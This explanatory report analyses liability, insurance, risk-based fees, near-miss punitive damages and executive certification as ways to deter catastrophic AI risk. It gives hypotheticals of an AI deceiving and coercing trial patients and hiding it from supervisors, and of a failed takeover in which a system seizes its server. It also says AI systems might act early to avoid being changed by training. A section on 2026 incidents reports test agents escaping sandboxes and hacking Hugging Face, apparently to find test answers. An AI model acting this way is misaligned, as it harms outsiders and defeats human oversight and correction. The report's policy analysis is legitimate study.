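Trout recommends a similar regime for AI, with compulsory insurance and strict liability that falls only on the developer, up to a cap. He would leave uninsurable risks to a government scheme. He argues that the cap should be well above what a developer could pay, but that raising it much beyond $200 billion would reduce AI development without making developers more careful. But a $200 billion cap would reduce the most the example developer could lose from $500 billion to $200 billion. On the risk curve used earlier,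 it would spend $0.7 billion on care instead of $1.6 billion, and it would profit from understating any risk up to 10%.

An AI pool would also have few members. Six developers that each promised $158 million would raise less than $1 billion. To cover a $10 trillion catastrophe, each would have to contribute about $1.7 trillion.

### Making rivals pay

Friedman would remove the nuclear scheme's fixed limit on contributions. Under his "shared residual liability", a developer that causes a catastrophe pays first, and the other frontier developers cover whatever it cannot. A formula would set each company's share by its riskiness, using factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. He takes the idea from the state funds that pay a failed insurer's customers.

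If six developers each had $500 billion and were all liable, victims of a $10 trillion catastrophe could collect $3 trillion instead of $500 billion. The rivals might also behave differently. If the example developer released a system with a 1% risk of causing such a catastrophe, each of the other five would face an expected loss of $5 billion. They would therefore have good reason to investigate the risk, and they could understand it better than most regulators. Friedman expects them to agree on common safety practices and outside audits, and to share tools for controlling AI systems. He suggests an antitrust exemption to ensure such agreements are legal.

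Friedman argues that a developer need not become less careful when its competitors share the bill. They could be required to pay only after the developer has used up its own money, so it would have as much to lose as before. He adds that the public already bears the cost of catastrophes that developers cannot pay for. His scheme would shift that cost to companies that can act to reduce the risk, and they would have even more reason to intervene if they suspected a competitor of becoming reckless.

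Friedman's answer is convincing for a developer considered alone, but his scheme could make a race worse. In Tan's model of two rivals, liability discourages a release only if it falls on the company that deploys and not on both. Friedman's scheme would bankrupt all six developers after any catastrophe, because they have $3 trillion of assets between them and the harm would be $10 trillion. A developer that expected a rival to release an equally dangerous system would therefore lose its $500 billion in a disaster whether it went first or waited.

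Limiting what each rival owes would mostly solve this. With a limit of $50 billion, the example developer would risk $500 billion by releasing a dangerous system itself and $50 billion by letting a rival release one. Victims would collect $750 billion instead of $3 trillion. Each rival would still expect to lose $500 million from a competitor's 1% risk, which is enough to pay for close scrutiny.

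### What developers would tell their insurers

A developer that understates its risk to a regulator would have a reason to give its insurer the same low estimate. Larger policies make more money available to pay claims, but they also increase what the developer saves by understating its risk. If the true risk is 1% and the insurer believes it is 0.1%, the developer saves $18 million a year in premiums on a $2 billion policy, $180 million on a $20 billion policy and $4.5 billion on a $500 billion policy.

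Insurers usually protect themselves by refusing to pay a customer who deceived them. That threat means little to a judgment-proof developer, because a catastrophe would take all its assets whether or not the insurer paid. If the insurer refused to pay, the victims would lose the cover. Lawmakers could require the insurer to pay victims even if the developer had lied, which would give the insurer a stronger reason to investigate before selling the policy.

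Premiums could also discourage developers from reporting smaller incidents. If reporting an incident led an insurer to raise the price of a $2 billion policy from 6% of the limit to 10%, it would cost the developer $80 million a year, which is 80 times the maximum fine under California's SB 53 for hiding the incident. The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* warns that badly designed policies can lead customers to delay reports, and that insured companies may favor safety measures that are easy to display over ones that work. Insurers could limit delays by charging more for late reports than for the incidents themselves.

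Insurance could still make a lie easier to prove. A developer that gave its insurer a risk estimate of 1% and the public an estimate of 0.1% would leave evidence of the lie in the insurer's files. If that raised the chance of detection from 5% to 25%, the fine needed to keep the example developer honest would fall from $400 billion to $80 billion. The regulator would need a legal right to see those files, because insurers have sometimes helped their customers avoid liability.

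An insurer loses money if a developer misleads it about risk, so it has a reason to check the developer's reports. But it would not spend much more on checking than it stands to lose. Mistaking a 1% annual risk for 0.1% on a $2 billion policy would cost it about $18 million a year on average. That would pay for a serious audit team, but the developer could gain $20 billion by misleading it.

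## Fees and damages charged before a catastrophe

An insurer charges only for the losses it covers, so the premium on a $2 billion policy leaves out almost all of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Two proposals would charge a developer for the whole expected harm, p × H, and collect the money while the developer can still pay. The example developer could never pay $10 trillion, but if its system has a 1% risk of causing that much harm, the expected harm is $100 billion, a fifth of its recoverable assets. It could afford the charge for any risk up to 5%.

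An accurate charge would also correct the developer's incentives. At a 1% risk, the developer would not pay $100 billion to release a system worth $20 billion. Below a 0.2% risk, the charge would be less than the gain and the developer would release the system, so it would choose the same limit as the regulator. On the risk curve used earlier, it would spend the efficient $4.6 billion on care instead of $1.6 billion, because each dollar of expected harm it prevented would reduce the charge by a dollar. The charge could also cover the risk of human extinction, for which nobody could sue afterwards.

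Both proposals require someone to estimate p. In one, a jury does so after a small accident, and in the other, a panel of experts does so before training starts.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of a victim's actual loss, usually to punish outrageous conduct. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes using them to charge developers for a catastrophe that could have happened but did not. The case must involve harm small enough for the developer to pay for, and the system must have failed in a way that could easily have ended much worse.

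His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each patient then receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 for their own harm.

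In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil adds the example of a failed takeover, in which a system scams people to gain resources and perhaps seizes its own server before somebody shuts it down. Weil says a developer might owe less if it could show good reason to be confident that its system had only narrow or short-term goals, though he doubts that many could.

The punitive damages cover only the risk of harms too large to insure. Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, and that he would start with a low threshold for what counts as uninsurable. A developer that proved it could buy $100 billion of cover would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms above that amount.

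Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is all the compensable harm expected from the system. EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how far precautions against an injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. EP is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average for all the compensable harms. The elasticity is 1 if measures that halve the injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%.

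Suppose the example developer releases a system with a 1% risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so N is $100 billion. The system's agents break into several companies and do $40 million of damage, while a separate billing fault overcharges customers by $10 million. Precautions that halved the break-ins would have cut the catastrophic risk by a quarter, an elasticity of 0.5. Fixing the bills would not have changed the risk, so its elasticity is zero. The average, weighted by loss, is 0.4. The companies together receive

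$100 billion × (40/50) × (0.5/0.4) = $100 billion,

and the overcharged customers only get their money back. A company that lost $4 million would collect $10 billion.

The developer can pay this award, but the threat of it deters a release only if a near miss is likely enough. If the developer expects a 10% chance of a near miss, the award costs it $10 billion on average, so it still releases a system worth $20 billion. The release is no longer profitable once the chance reaches 20%.

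Weil's definition of CT as *expected* harm could correct for this. If the accidents had only a 25% chance of happening, the expected compensable harm would be a quarter of the actual $50 million, so every award would quadruple and the total would be $400 billion. (He also describes CT as the harm a system has actually done, which would leave the total at $100 billion.) But if the chance of a near miss is below 20%, the corrected total exceeds the developer's $500 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof again. Below 4%, even the risk of losing everything would not outweigh the gain.

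### Legal barriers

A plaintiff has to win an ordinary lawsuit before any of this applies. Weil expects negligence to be hard to prove when nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system, because the plaintiff must point to a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. He therefore wants courts to treat training and deploying certain AI systems as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like storing explosives, for which the law imposes strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are generally reluctant to add to the list of such activities.

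Punitive damages are a larger obstacle. Trout objects that Weil's use of them would be unprecedented, would require a change throughout tort law (the law of civil wrongs) and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Courts normally require malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a large multiple of the plaintiff's loss. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the loss would satisfy due process. The award in the clinical trial is 200 times the loss, and the one against the example developer is 2,500 times the loss. At nine times, the hacked companies would collect $360 million, less than 2% of what the developer gained.

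Weil replies that the best reason for punitive damages is that ordinary damages sometimes deter too little, even when there is no malice. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) also recommends expanding punitive damages to address catastrophic, uninsurable risks. But Weil told Filan that he does not expect courts to follow his advice, since they have not followed Polinsky and Shavell, who argued that punitive damages should make up for the wrongdoers who escape liability. He is more hopeful about legislatures. A state could drop the malice requirement by statute, which would also give developers advance warning and so answer part of the due-process objection. But a statute could not override the Constitution, so the limit on multiples might remain.

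### Juries and small probabilities

A jury would have to decide whether a release carried a risk of 1%, 0.1% or one in a million. It would also have to ignore the accident to some extent, because N is what a reasonable developer would have estimated when it trained or deployed the system. Weil suggests using one set of model tests to estimate the chance that the system could cause a particular catastrophe, and another to estimate the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were 10% and 1%, that catastrophe alone would add 0.1 percentage points to the risk, or $10 billion to N.

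Weil accepts that juries would make mistakes. He argues that awards need to be right only on average, and that any policy on AI risk relies at least implicitly on similar estimates. Regulators also have to make their estimates earlier, before a system's failure has provided evidence of how dangerous it was.

But errors do not average out for a company with limited assets. Suppose the true expected harm is $300 billion, and juries award $600 billion half the time and nothing otherwise. The average award is correct, but the example developer can pay at most $500 billion, so it expects to pay only $250 billion. Trout adds that if awards vary widely, a developer may find a good legal team a safer investment than better precautions.

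The economist Robin Hanson had earlier suggested a fixed formula that would leave juries less discretion by increasing damages with each item an incident matched on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil considers the formula arbitrary and thinks many of the items are matters of degree, so juries would still have to use their judgment. He would welcome a better formula that legislators could write into a statute, but he does not think anyone has one yet.

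Near-miss damages could also make risk reports less honest. A developer that published a 1% risk estimate would give every future plaintiff evidence for a $100 billion award, while one that published 0.1% could argue for $10 billion. If the developer expected a 25% chance of a near miss, publishing the lower figure would save it $22.5 billion on average. Plaintiffs could look for internal documents that contradicted the report, but they, like a regulator, would have difficulty proving what the company believed.

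### Hidden accidents and missing warnings

Charging billions for a small accident gives developers a strong reason to prevent small accidents, even if this doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. Weil's formula is meant to limit this problem. A precaution that reduces small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk lowers CT but not N, so the expected punitive damages stay the same. He acknowledges that this fails if a developer eliminates compensable accidents entirely, because then nobody can sue. A developer could also avoid lawsuits by hiding its accidents. If it faced a $100 billion award, it would gain far more by concealing a break-in than it could lose under SB 53, which caps the fine at $1 million.

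The proposal also fails if a catastrophe comes without warning. Filan suggests that a highly capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replies that some systems will probably cause harm short of catastrophe, because they have narrow goals or because they act too early to avoid being changed by further training. Still, Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that near-miss damages would not work for risks unlikely to produce warning shots. He would add compulsory insurance, with requirements that rise with a system's dangerous capabilities. This would also restrain a developer that doesn't believe in the risk.

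Courts are also slow. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a tort claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before then. Weil argues that an expected award can change a developer's behavior before any court orders one, especially if a statute has set the rules. But an expected award has this effect only if the developer expects to be solvent when the judgment arrives.

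### A government indemnity with a risk-based fee

Trout's 2024 proposal, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, would require anyone training a model above a certain size to pay a fee for each training run, before any accident occurs. The government would take on the developer's liability for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. The fee would depend on the model's *effective compute*, the number of computing operations used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.

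A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and the regular expert survey described earlier would supply the probabilities. For example, respondents might estimate how likely a disaster is within a certain time for a model trained with a certain amount of compute. Only those who had taken part in the latest survey could train a frontier model.

Trout argues that these fees would lead to less litigation than near-miss damages and make it clearer to developers which risks to reduce. He would spend some of the money on safety research, using a matching formula that favors projects with many backers. Under the standard version of the formula, if four developers each gave a project $1 million, the government would raise the total to $16 million. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing.

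The survey pays respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gives the highest scores to answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether a risk is above 0.5%. Respondents predict, on average, that 20% will say yes, but 30% do. "Yes" is then 1.5 times as common as predicted and scores the natural logarithm of 1.5, or about +0.41. "No" gets 70% instead of the predicted 80% and scores −0.13. Respondents also earn points for predicting the results accurately, and the government converts the points into money.

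This rewards honesty because people's own opinions affect what they expect others to think. An expert who has seen a worrying test result will suspect others have seen similar results. She therefore expects "yes" to be more common than the average respondent predicts, so she expects her true answer to score best.

The method breaks down if the experts share an interest in a low fee. An expert who expects most others to lie no longer has a reason to think an honest answer will score well. A group could also agree to say "no" while predicting that most people will say "yes", which would make "no" look surprisingly common. They would lose points for bad predictions, but a lower fee could be worth far more. Trout proposes rewarding whistleblowers and preventing participants from polling other experts just before the survey.

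Calculating each developer's fee without using its own answers, as Trout suggests, would put developers in a prisoner's dilemma. They would all pay less if they all gave low estimates, but each could raise its competitors' fees by giving a higher one. That might encourage developers to be honest, or to exaggerate the risks of their rivals' systems. A handful of companies that answer the same survey every year might also find it fairly easy to keep to an agreement to give low estimates.

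### When the fee rests on the developer's own figure

If the government charged each developer according to its own risk report, a fee meant to ensure honest reporting would depend on the reported risk. The table shows what the example developer would pay if its system had a true risk of 1%. The government pays the victims, so the developer owes nothing more after a catastrophe.

| Risk the developer reports | Fee | Gain or loss from a release worth $20 billion |
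|---|---|---|
| 1% (the truth) | $100 billion | $80 billion loss, so it does not release |
| 0.2% | $20 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $10 billion gain |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $19 billion gain |

Reporting a 0.1% risk instead of 1% cuts the fee by $90 billion and makes a dangerous release profitable. Reporting an even lower figure lets the developer keep nearly all of the gain from release. Without the indemnity, the developer would have expected to lose $5 billion to a catastrophe, so paying $1 billion for complete protection would leave it better off than it would be without the program.

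The fee would also give some developers a new reason to lie. Under a fixed limit, a developer with a true risk of 0.05% could report it honestly and deploy. Under the fee, it would owe $5 billion and could save $4.5 billion by reporting 0.005%. A developer with a system worth $200 billion and a true risk of 1% would profit from release even after paying a $100 billion fee, but it would save $90 billion by claiming a risk of 0.1%. With a 25% chance of detection, deterring that lie would require a $360 billion fine.

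A survey of outside experts removes the direct link between the developer's report and the fee, but the experts may know little about a new system beyond what the developer has published. If they all trusted a false estimate of 0.1%, they could answer honestly, earn their payments and still set the fee at $10 billion. The Bayesian Truth Serum draws out what experts believe, so it cannot correct a mistake they all share.

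A fee based on compute is much harder to manipulate, because an auditor can check how much a company used. But it does little to reward care. Trout criticizes the old indemnity fee for nuclear plants for the same reason. The government calculated that fee as a plant's maximum power times a fixed number, so an operator could lower it only by building a smaller plant. Weil similarly points out that a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks. A fee that rewards a careful developer therefore requires information about its particular system, and most of that information comes from the developer.

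### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, apparently looking for the answers to their test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators traced about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets.

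Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also describes attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

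By the time California sued, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but it had told state investigators about more than 80. Not all were successful attacks on outsiders. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed the first of the two lawsuits on September 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law. It also relies on a state law, in force since January, that stops a company from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. The nonprofit says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to educating officials and the public about the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI sued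 by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. It wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. When the suit was filed, no court had ruled on the allegations, so neither case had yet resulted in a fine for OpenAI.

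The state wants $2,500 from each of the two named defendants for every violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million people who read a misleading safety statement, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits may be hard to identify, because the agents ran mainly on an internal research model.

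A near-miss rule would have charged OpenAI for the catastrophe its tests might have caused. Nobody has established how likely the tests were to cause one, so the table shows the total punitive damages for four probabilities a jury might find. It uses the $1 trillion catastrophe from Weil's example and the $10 trillion one from the example developer.

| Risk the jury finds | Award if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion | Award if it would cost $10 trillion |
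|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $1 million | $10 million |
| 0.01% | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $100 billion |

By the rough estimate given earlier, OpenAI has somewhat more than $100 billion, which is enough to pay any of these awards, though the largest would take most of it. The calculation depends most on the jury's finding, and two honest experts could easily disagree about it by a factor of 100.

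The incidents are good evidence that near misses happen and can happen often. OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot". The incidents also support the worry about concealment. OpenAI publicly disclosed only about a third of its incidents, when a disclosed incident carried no charge of this kind. If billions had been at stake for each system, it would have had a much stronger reason to keep quiet, although it could not have hidden the Hugging Face attack, which the victim announced first.

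The rule would not have covered some incidents because they harmed nobody who could sue. For example, on September 20, an agent allegedly got out of its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before reviewers stepped in. Such a failure of oversight may be better evidence of catastrophic risk than a small theft.

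Trout's fee would have applied to that run, and to the research model behind most of the July attack, because developers would pay for each training run whether or not they released the model. The amount would have depended on what the experts knew beforehand. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI was assuring the public at the time that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight.

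## Personal certification of risk reports by executives

Fines, bonds and insurance premiums all come out of a company's money, so none of them can cost a developer more than it owns. A court can imprison a person even if their company has nothing left, and the company cannot serve the sentence for them. Lawmakers could extend this threat to risk reports by requiring a named executive to certify that the report is true, with penalties, including prison, if it is not.

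Shavell included criminal penalties among his remedies for people with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Someone who would risk their money may still be deterred by the threat of prison. He added that imprisonment is costly to society. A fine transfers money, while a prison term uses public funds and years of the prisoner's life.

### How far the fear of prison goes

The example developer stands to gain $20 billion by understating its risk, but the person who signs the report gains only through their own shares and pay. Suppose a conviction would mean ten years in prison, and the signer's only gain from lying were the rise in the value of their shares. The table shows how much the signer would have to value avoiding each year in prison for lying to leave them worse off in expectation.

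| Signer's stake in the company | Personal gain from the lie | With a 1% chance of conviction | With a 5% chance | With a 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (a founder) | $2 billion | $20 billion a year | $4 billion | $800 million |
| 1% (a long-serving chief executive) | $200 million | $2 billion | $400 million | $80 million |
| 0.01% (a salaried manager) | $2 million | $20 million | $4 million | $800,000 |

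Most salaried managers would probably be honest if the chance of conviction were 5%. The founder's figures make deterrence look hopeless, but they understate the effect of prison on the very rich. Another $2 billion matters little to someone who already has several billion, and that person would presumably pay a great deal to stay free.

The chance of conviction deters more than the length of the sentence. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed decades of research on deterrence, concludes that the likelihood of being caught discourages crime far more than severe punishment does. Longer sentences also stop adding deterrence once they exceed a person's remaining life, just as larger fines do once they exceed a company's assets. A 60-year-old with perhaps 25 years left would serve no more time under a 50-year sentence than under a 25-year one.

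If prosecutors acted only after a catastrophe, the threat of prison would be weak even if a sentence were certain to follow. At a 1% risk of catastrophe, a 20-year term amounts to an expected loss of about 73 days. If half of that risk were a risk of human extinction, the expected loss would be about 37 days, because neither prison nor a lawsuit deters a signer who expects to die in the catastrophe. Like fines, prison terms have to be imposed when someone discovers the lie, before any disaster.

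### What Sarbanes-Oxley makes executives sign

The best-known certification law is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Senior executives at both companies claimed they had not known what their accountants were doing. The act makes that excuse harder to use by requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer of every public company to certify its accounts.

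Under section 302, both officers sign a statement with each annual and quarterly report. They certify that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no important falsehood or omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's internal controls (the procedures that bring important information to them). They certify that they have evaluated how well some of those controls work and have told the auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces this section with civil penalties.

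Section 906 also requires the same two officers to sign a shorter statement that the report complies with the securities laws and fairly presents the company's condition. An officer who signs knowing that the statement is untrue faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. The act does not explain how "knowing" differs from "willful".

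Both sections depend on what the signer knew. An executive who signs a false report in good faith, after a reasonable effort to check it, commits no crime under section 906.

### Prosecutions and the Scrushy trial

The first big test involved HealthSouth, an Alabama-based chain of rehabilitation hospitals that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. In 2003, its founder, Richard Scrushy, became the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. All five people who had served as the company's chief financial officer pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud and testified against him.

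Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him and were lying to earn shorter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 remaining counts. In 2009 a judge in a shareholder lawsuit, where the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, found him responsible for the fraud. The judge ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion, far more than he could pay.

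The trial shows how hard it is to prove what a chief executive knew. The prosecutors had five senior witnesses and could easily show that the accounts were false. A prosecutor who accused an AI executive of understating a probability might have no such witnesses and no easy way to show that the estimate was too low.

Prosecutors have charged only a handful of people with false certification. Executives of public companies in the United States sign roughly 32,000 certifications a year, assuming about 4,000 listed companies with two signers and four reports each. Ten years after the act passed, the Wall Street Journal headlined an article about the certification rules "Law's Big Weapon Sits Idle".

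The low number is partly misleading, because prosecutors who can prove that an executive knew about a fraud can usually use the same evidence to charge securities fraud or wire fraud. The SEC also regularly adds false certification to its civil cases. But Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2023 that only a third of corporate frauds are detected, and that about 10% of large American public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. False risk estimates would probably be detected even less often, because forecasts are much harder to audit than accounts.

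### Investors and accountants after 2002

A month before Congress passed the act, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their latest accounts, most of them by mid-August 2002. This let researchers study how share prices responded to the sworn statements. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues found that investors hardly reacted, while Hsihui Chang and colleagues found that companies' shares rose when their executives swore to the accounts. Beverly Hirtle of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also found that shares rose in her study of bank holding companies.

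Hirtle's explanation was that outsiders find banks' finances unusually hard to judge, so a personal guarantee reveals more about a bank than about a shoe manufacturer. The risks of an AI system are at least as hard for outsiders to judge. But investors could not have learned much from the signatures about companies whose accounts they already trusted, and by August 2002 they already knew which companies were in trouble.

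The most useful evidence on behavior comes from studies of earnings management, in which executives manipulate reported profits to reach a target. A 2008 paper by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared the periods before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Manipulation through accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, rose steadily until 2002 and then fell. Manipulation through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, fell before the act and rose afterwards.

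Executives appear to have switched from a method their signature covered to one it did not. An AI developer that had to certify its test results could likewise run fewer or weaker tests.

Nobody can be sure how much of the change the signatures caused. The scandals had also frightened executives and auditors, and the same act created a new regulator for auditors and required more testing of internal controls.

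### Bankers, grocers and egg farmers

Britain took a different approach after the financial crisis of 2008. By the end of 2012, the regulator had fined only one senior manager of the failed bank HBOS, Peter Cummings, who paid £500,000. Parliament then created the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Each senior manager of a bank needs the regulators' approval and has a written statement of their areas of responsibility. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can fine or ban the manager if they prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

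The same reforms created a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for senior managers whose decisions cause their bank to fail. Prosecutors must show that the manager knew the decision might cause the failure, that their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position, and that the decision did cause the failure. No one appears to have been prosecuted under this law.

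The regulators have used their milder powers more often. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The Financial Conduct Authority later banned him from senior roles because he had approved a misleading letter from Barclays to the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban and set the accompanying fine at about £1.1 million. Approving the letter was close to certifying a risk report, but investigators could check its claims about past contacts against emails, whereas a risk estimate is a judgment about the future.

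American food and drug law goes further and does not require prosecutors to prove that the executive knew about the violation. Under the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, an executive is guilty of a minor crime if the company broke the law and the executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation. The Supreme Court confirmed the rule in 1975 in the case of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, who was fined a total of $250 after inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse.

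Sentences can be heavier than that. In 2010, eggs from an Iowa company owned by Austin "Jack" DeCoster made thousands of people ill with salmonella. He and his son pleaded guilty, although prosecutors did not claim either man knew the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016.

| Rule | What the executive answers for | What prosecutors must prove about the executive's mind | Longest prison term | Use so far |
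|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | A false certification of a company's report | Knew it was false | 10 years, or 20 if willful | A handful of cases |
| UK offense of causing a bank to fail | A decision that brought the bank down | Knew of the risk of failure, and acted far below the expected standard | 7 years | No known prosecutions |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | A violation the executive could have prevented | Nothing | 1 year for a first offense | Occasional cases, usually without prison |

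The crimes with the longest sentences are the hardest to prove, so executives rarely face those sentences. Under an officer doctrine for risk reports, prosecutors would not have to prove what the chief executive believed. The law could make it a minor crime for the chief executive to file a report that leaves out a required test result, even if someone else left it out. At a 25% chance of conviction, a three-month sentence amounts to about three weeks in expectation. That could make a chief executive check that the report is complete, but it would not outweigh a $200 million gain.

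### The perjury clause in SB 1047

California almost adopted personal certification in 2024. The original version of SB 1047 would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify each year under penalty of perjury that the company was complying with the bill. Perjury in California means willfully stating something important that the speaker knows is false, and it carries up to four years in prison.

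Opponents suggested that founders could go to prison for an honest mistake about a model's safety. Brookings (2024) listed the perjury provision among those that opponents had misrepresented. Brookings' criticism is fair, since an honest mistake is not perjury. However, founders could reasonably worry about an expensive investigation even if they expected to win.

The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, removed the perjury penalty in August, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the certifications became "statements of compliance" that developers would send to the state Attorney General, and the bill no longer created any new criminal liability. The same amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer whose false statement was discovered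 before it endangered anyone would therefore have paid no civil penalty. Penalties that depend on actual or imminent harm are a particularly weak deterrent for a judgment-proof company. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill.

### Who signs under current laws and bills

SB 53, the successor to SB 1047, does not require any officer to sign a risk report. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law's approach as trusting developers, which hold most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws of California, New York and Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and does not list personal certification. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers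 to designate senior staff responsible for compliance, but this is a much weaker duty than requiring those staff to swear to a report.

The pending federal FRONTIER bill requires signatures only from outsiders. The lead auditor signs the annual compliance audit, and the lead partner of the verification organization certifies that its assessment is accurate, that it omits nothing important and that the organization has no conflicts of interest. Nobody at the developer has to certify anything, even though people there know the most about the system and the outside signatories rely on the developer for much of their information.

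The U.S. House bill bans verifiers from knowingly making material misrepresentations, and the Commerce Department could revoke the license of one that did. But the bill's section on verifiers sets fines only for developers. It also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

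The bill's ten-year prison term for willfully defying an emergency order would apply to a chief executive who told engineers to keep a banned model running, but it does not cover false reports.

Other proposals from 2026 also do not require an executive's signature. The draft bill Anthropic has shared with members of Congress would require public reports, whistleblower protection and regular reviews by outside evaluators, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison term for developing superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Because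 the penalty is for building the system, it would not make reports about lawful AI systems more honest. It could also discourage honesty, because a developer that reported very advanced capabilities would be providing evidence against its own staff.

### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document that commits the companies to four layers of controls and audits.

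- Internal controls monitor each model during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

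The companies also agreed to meet to set common standards. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), though its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). It names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose its own (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

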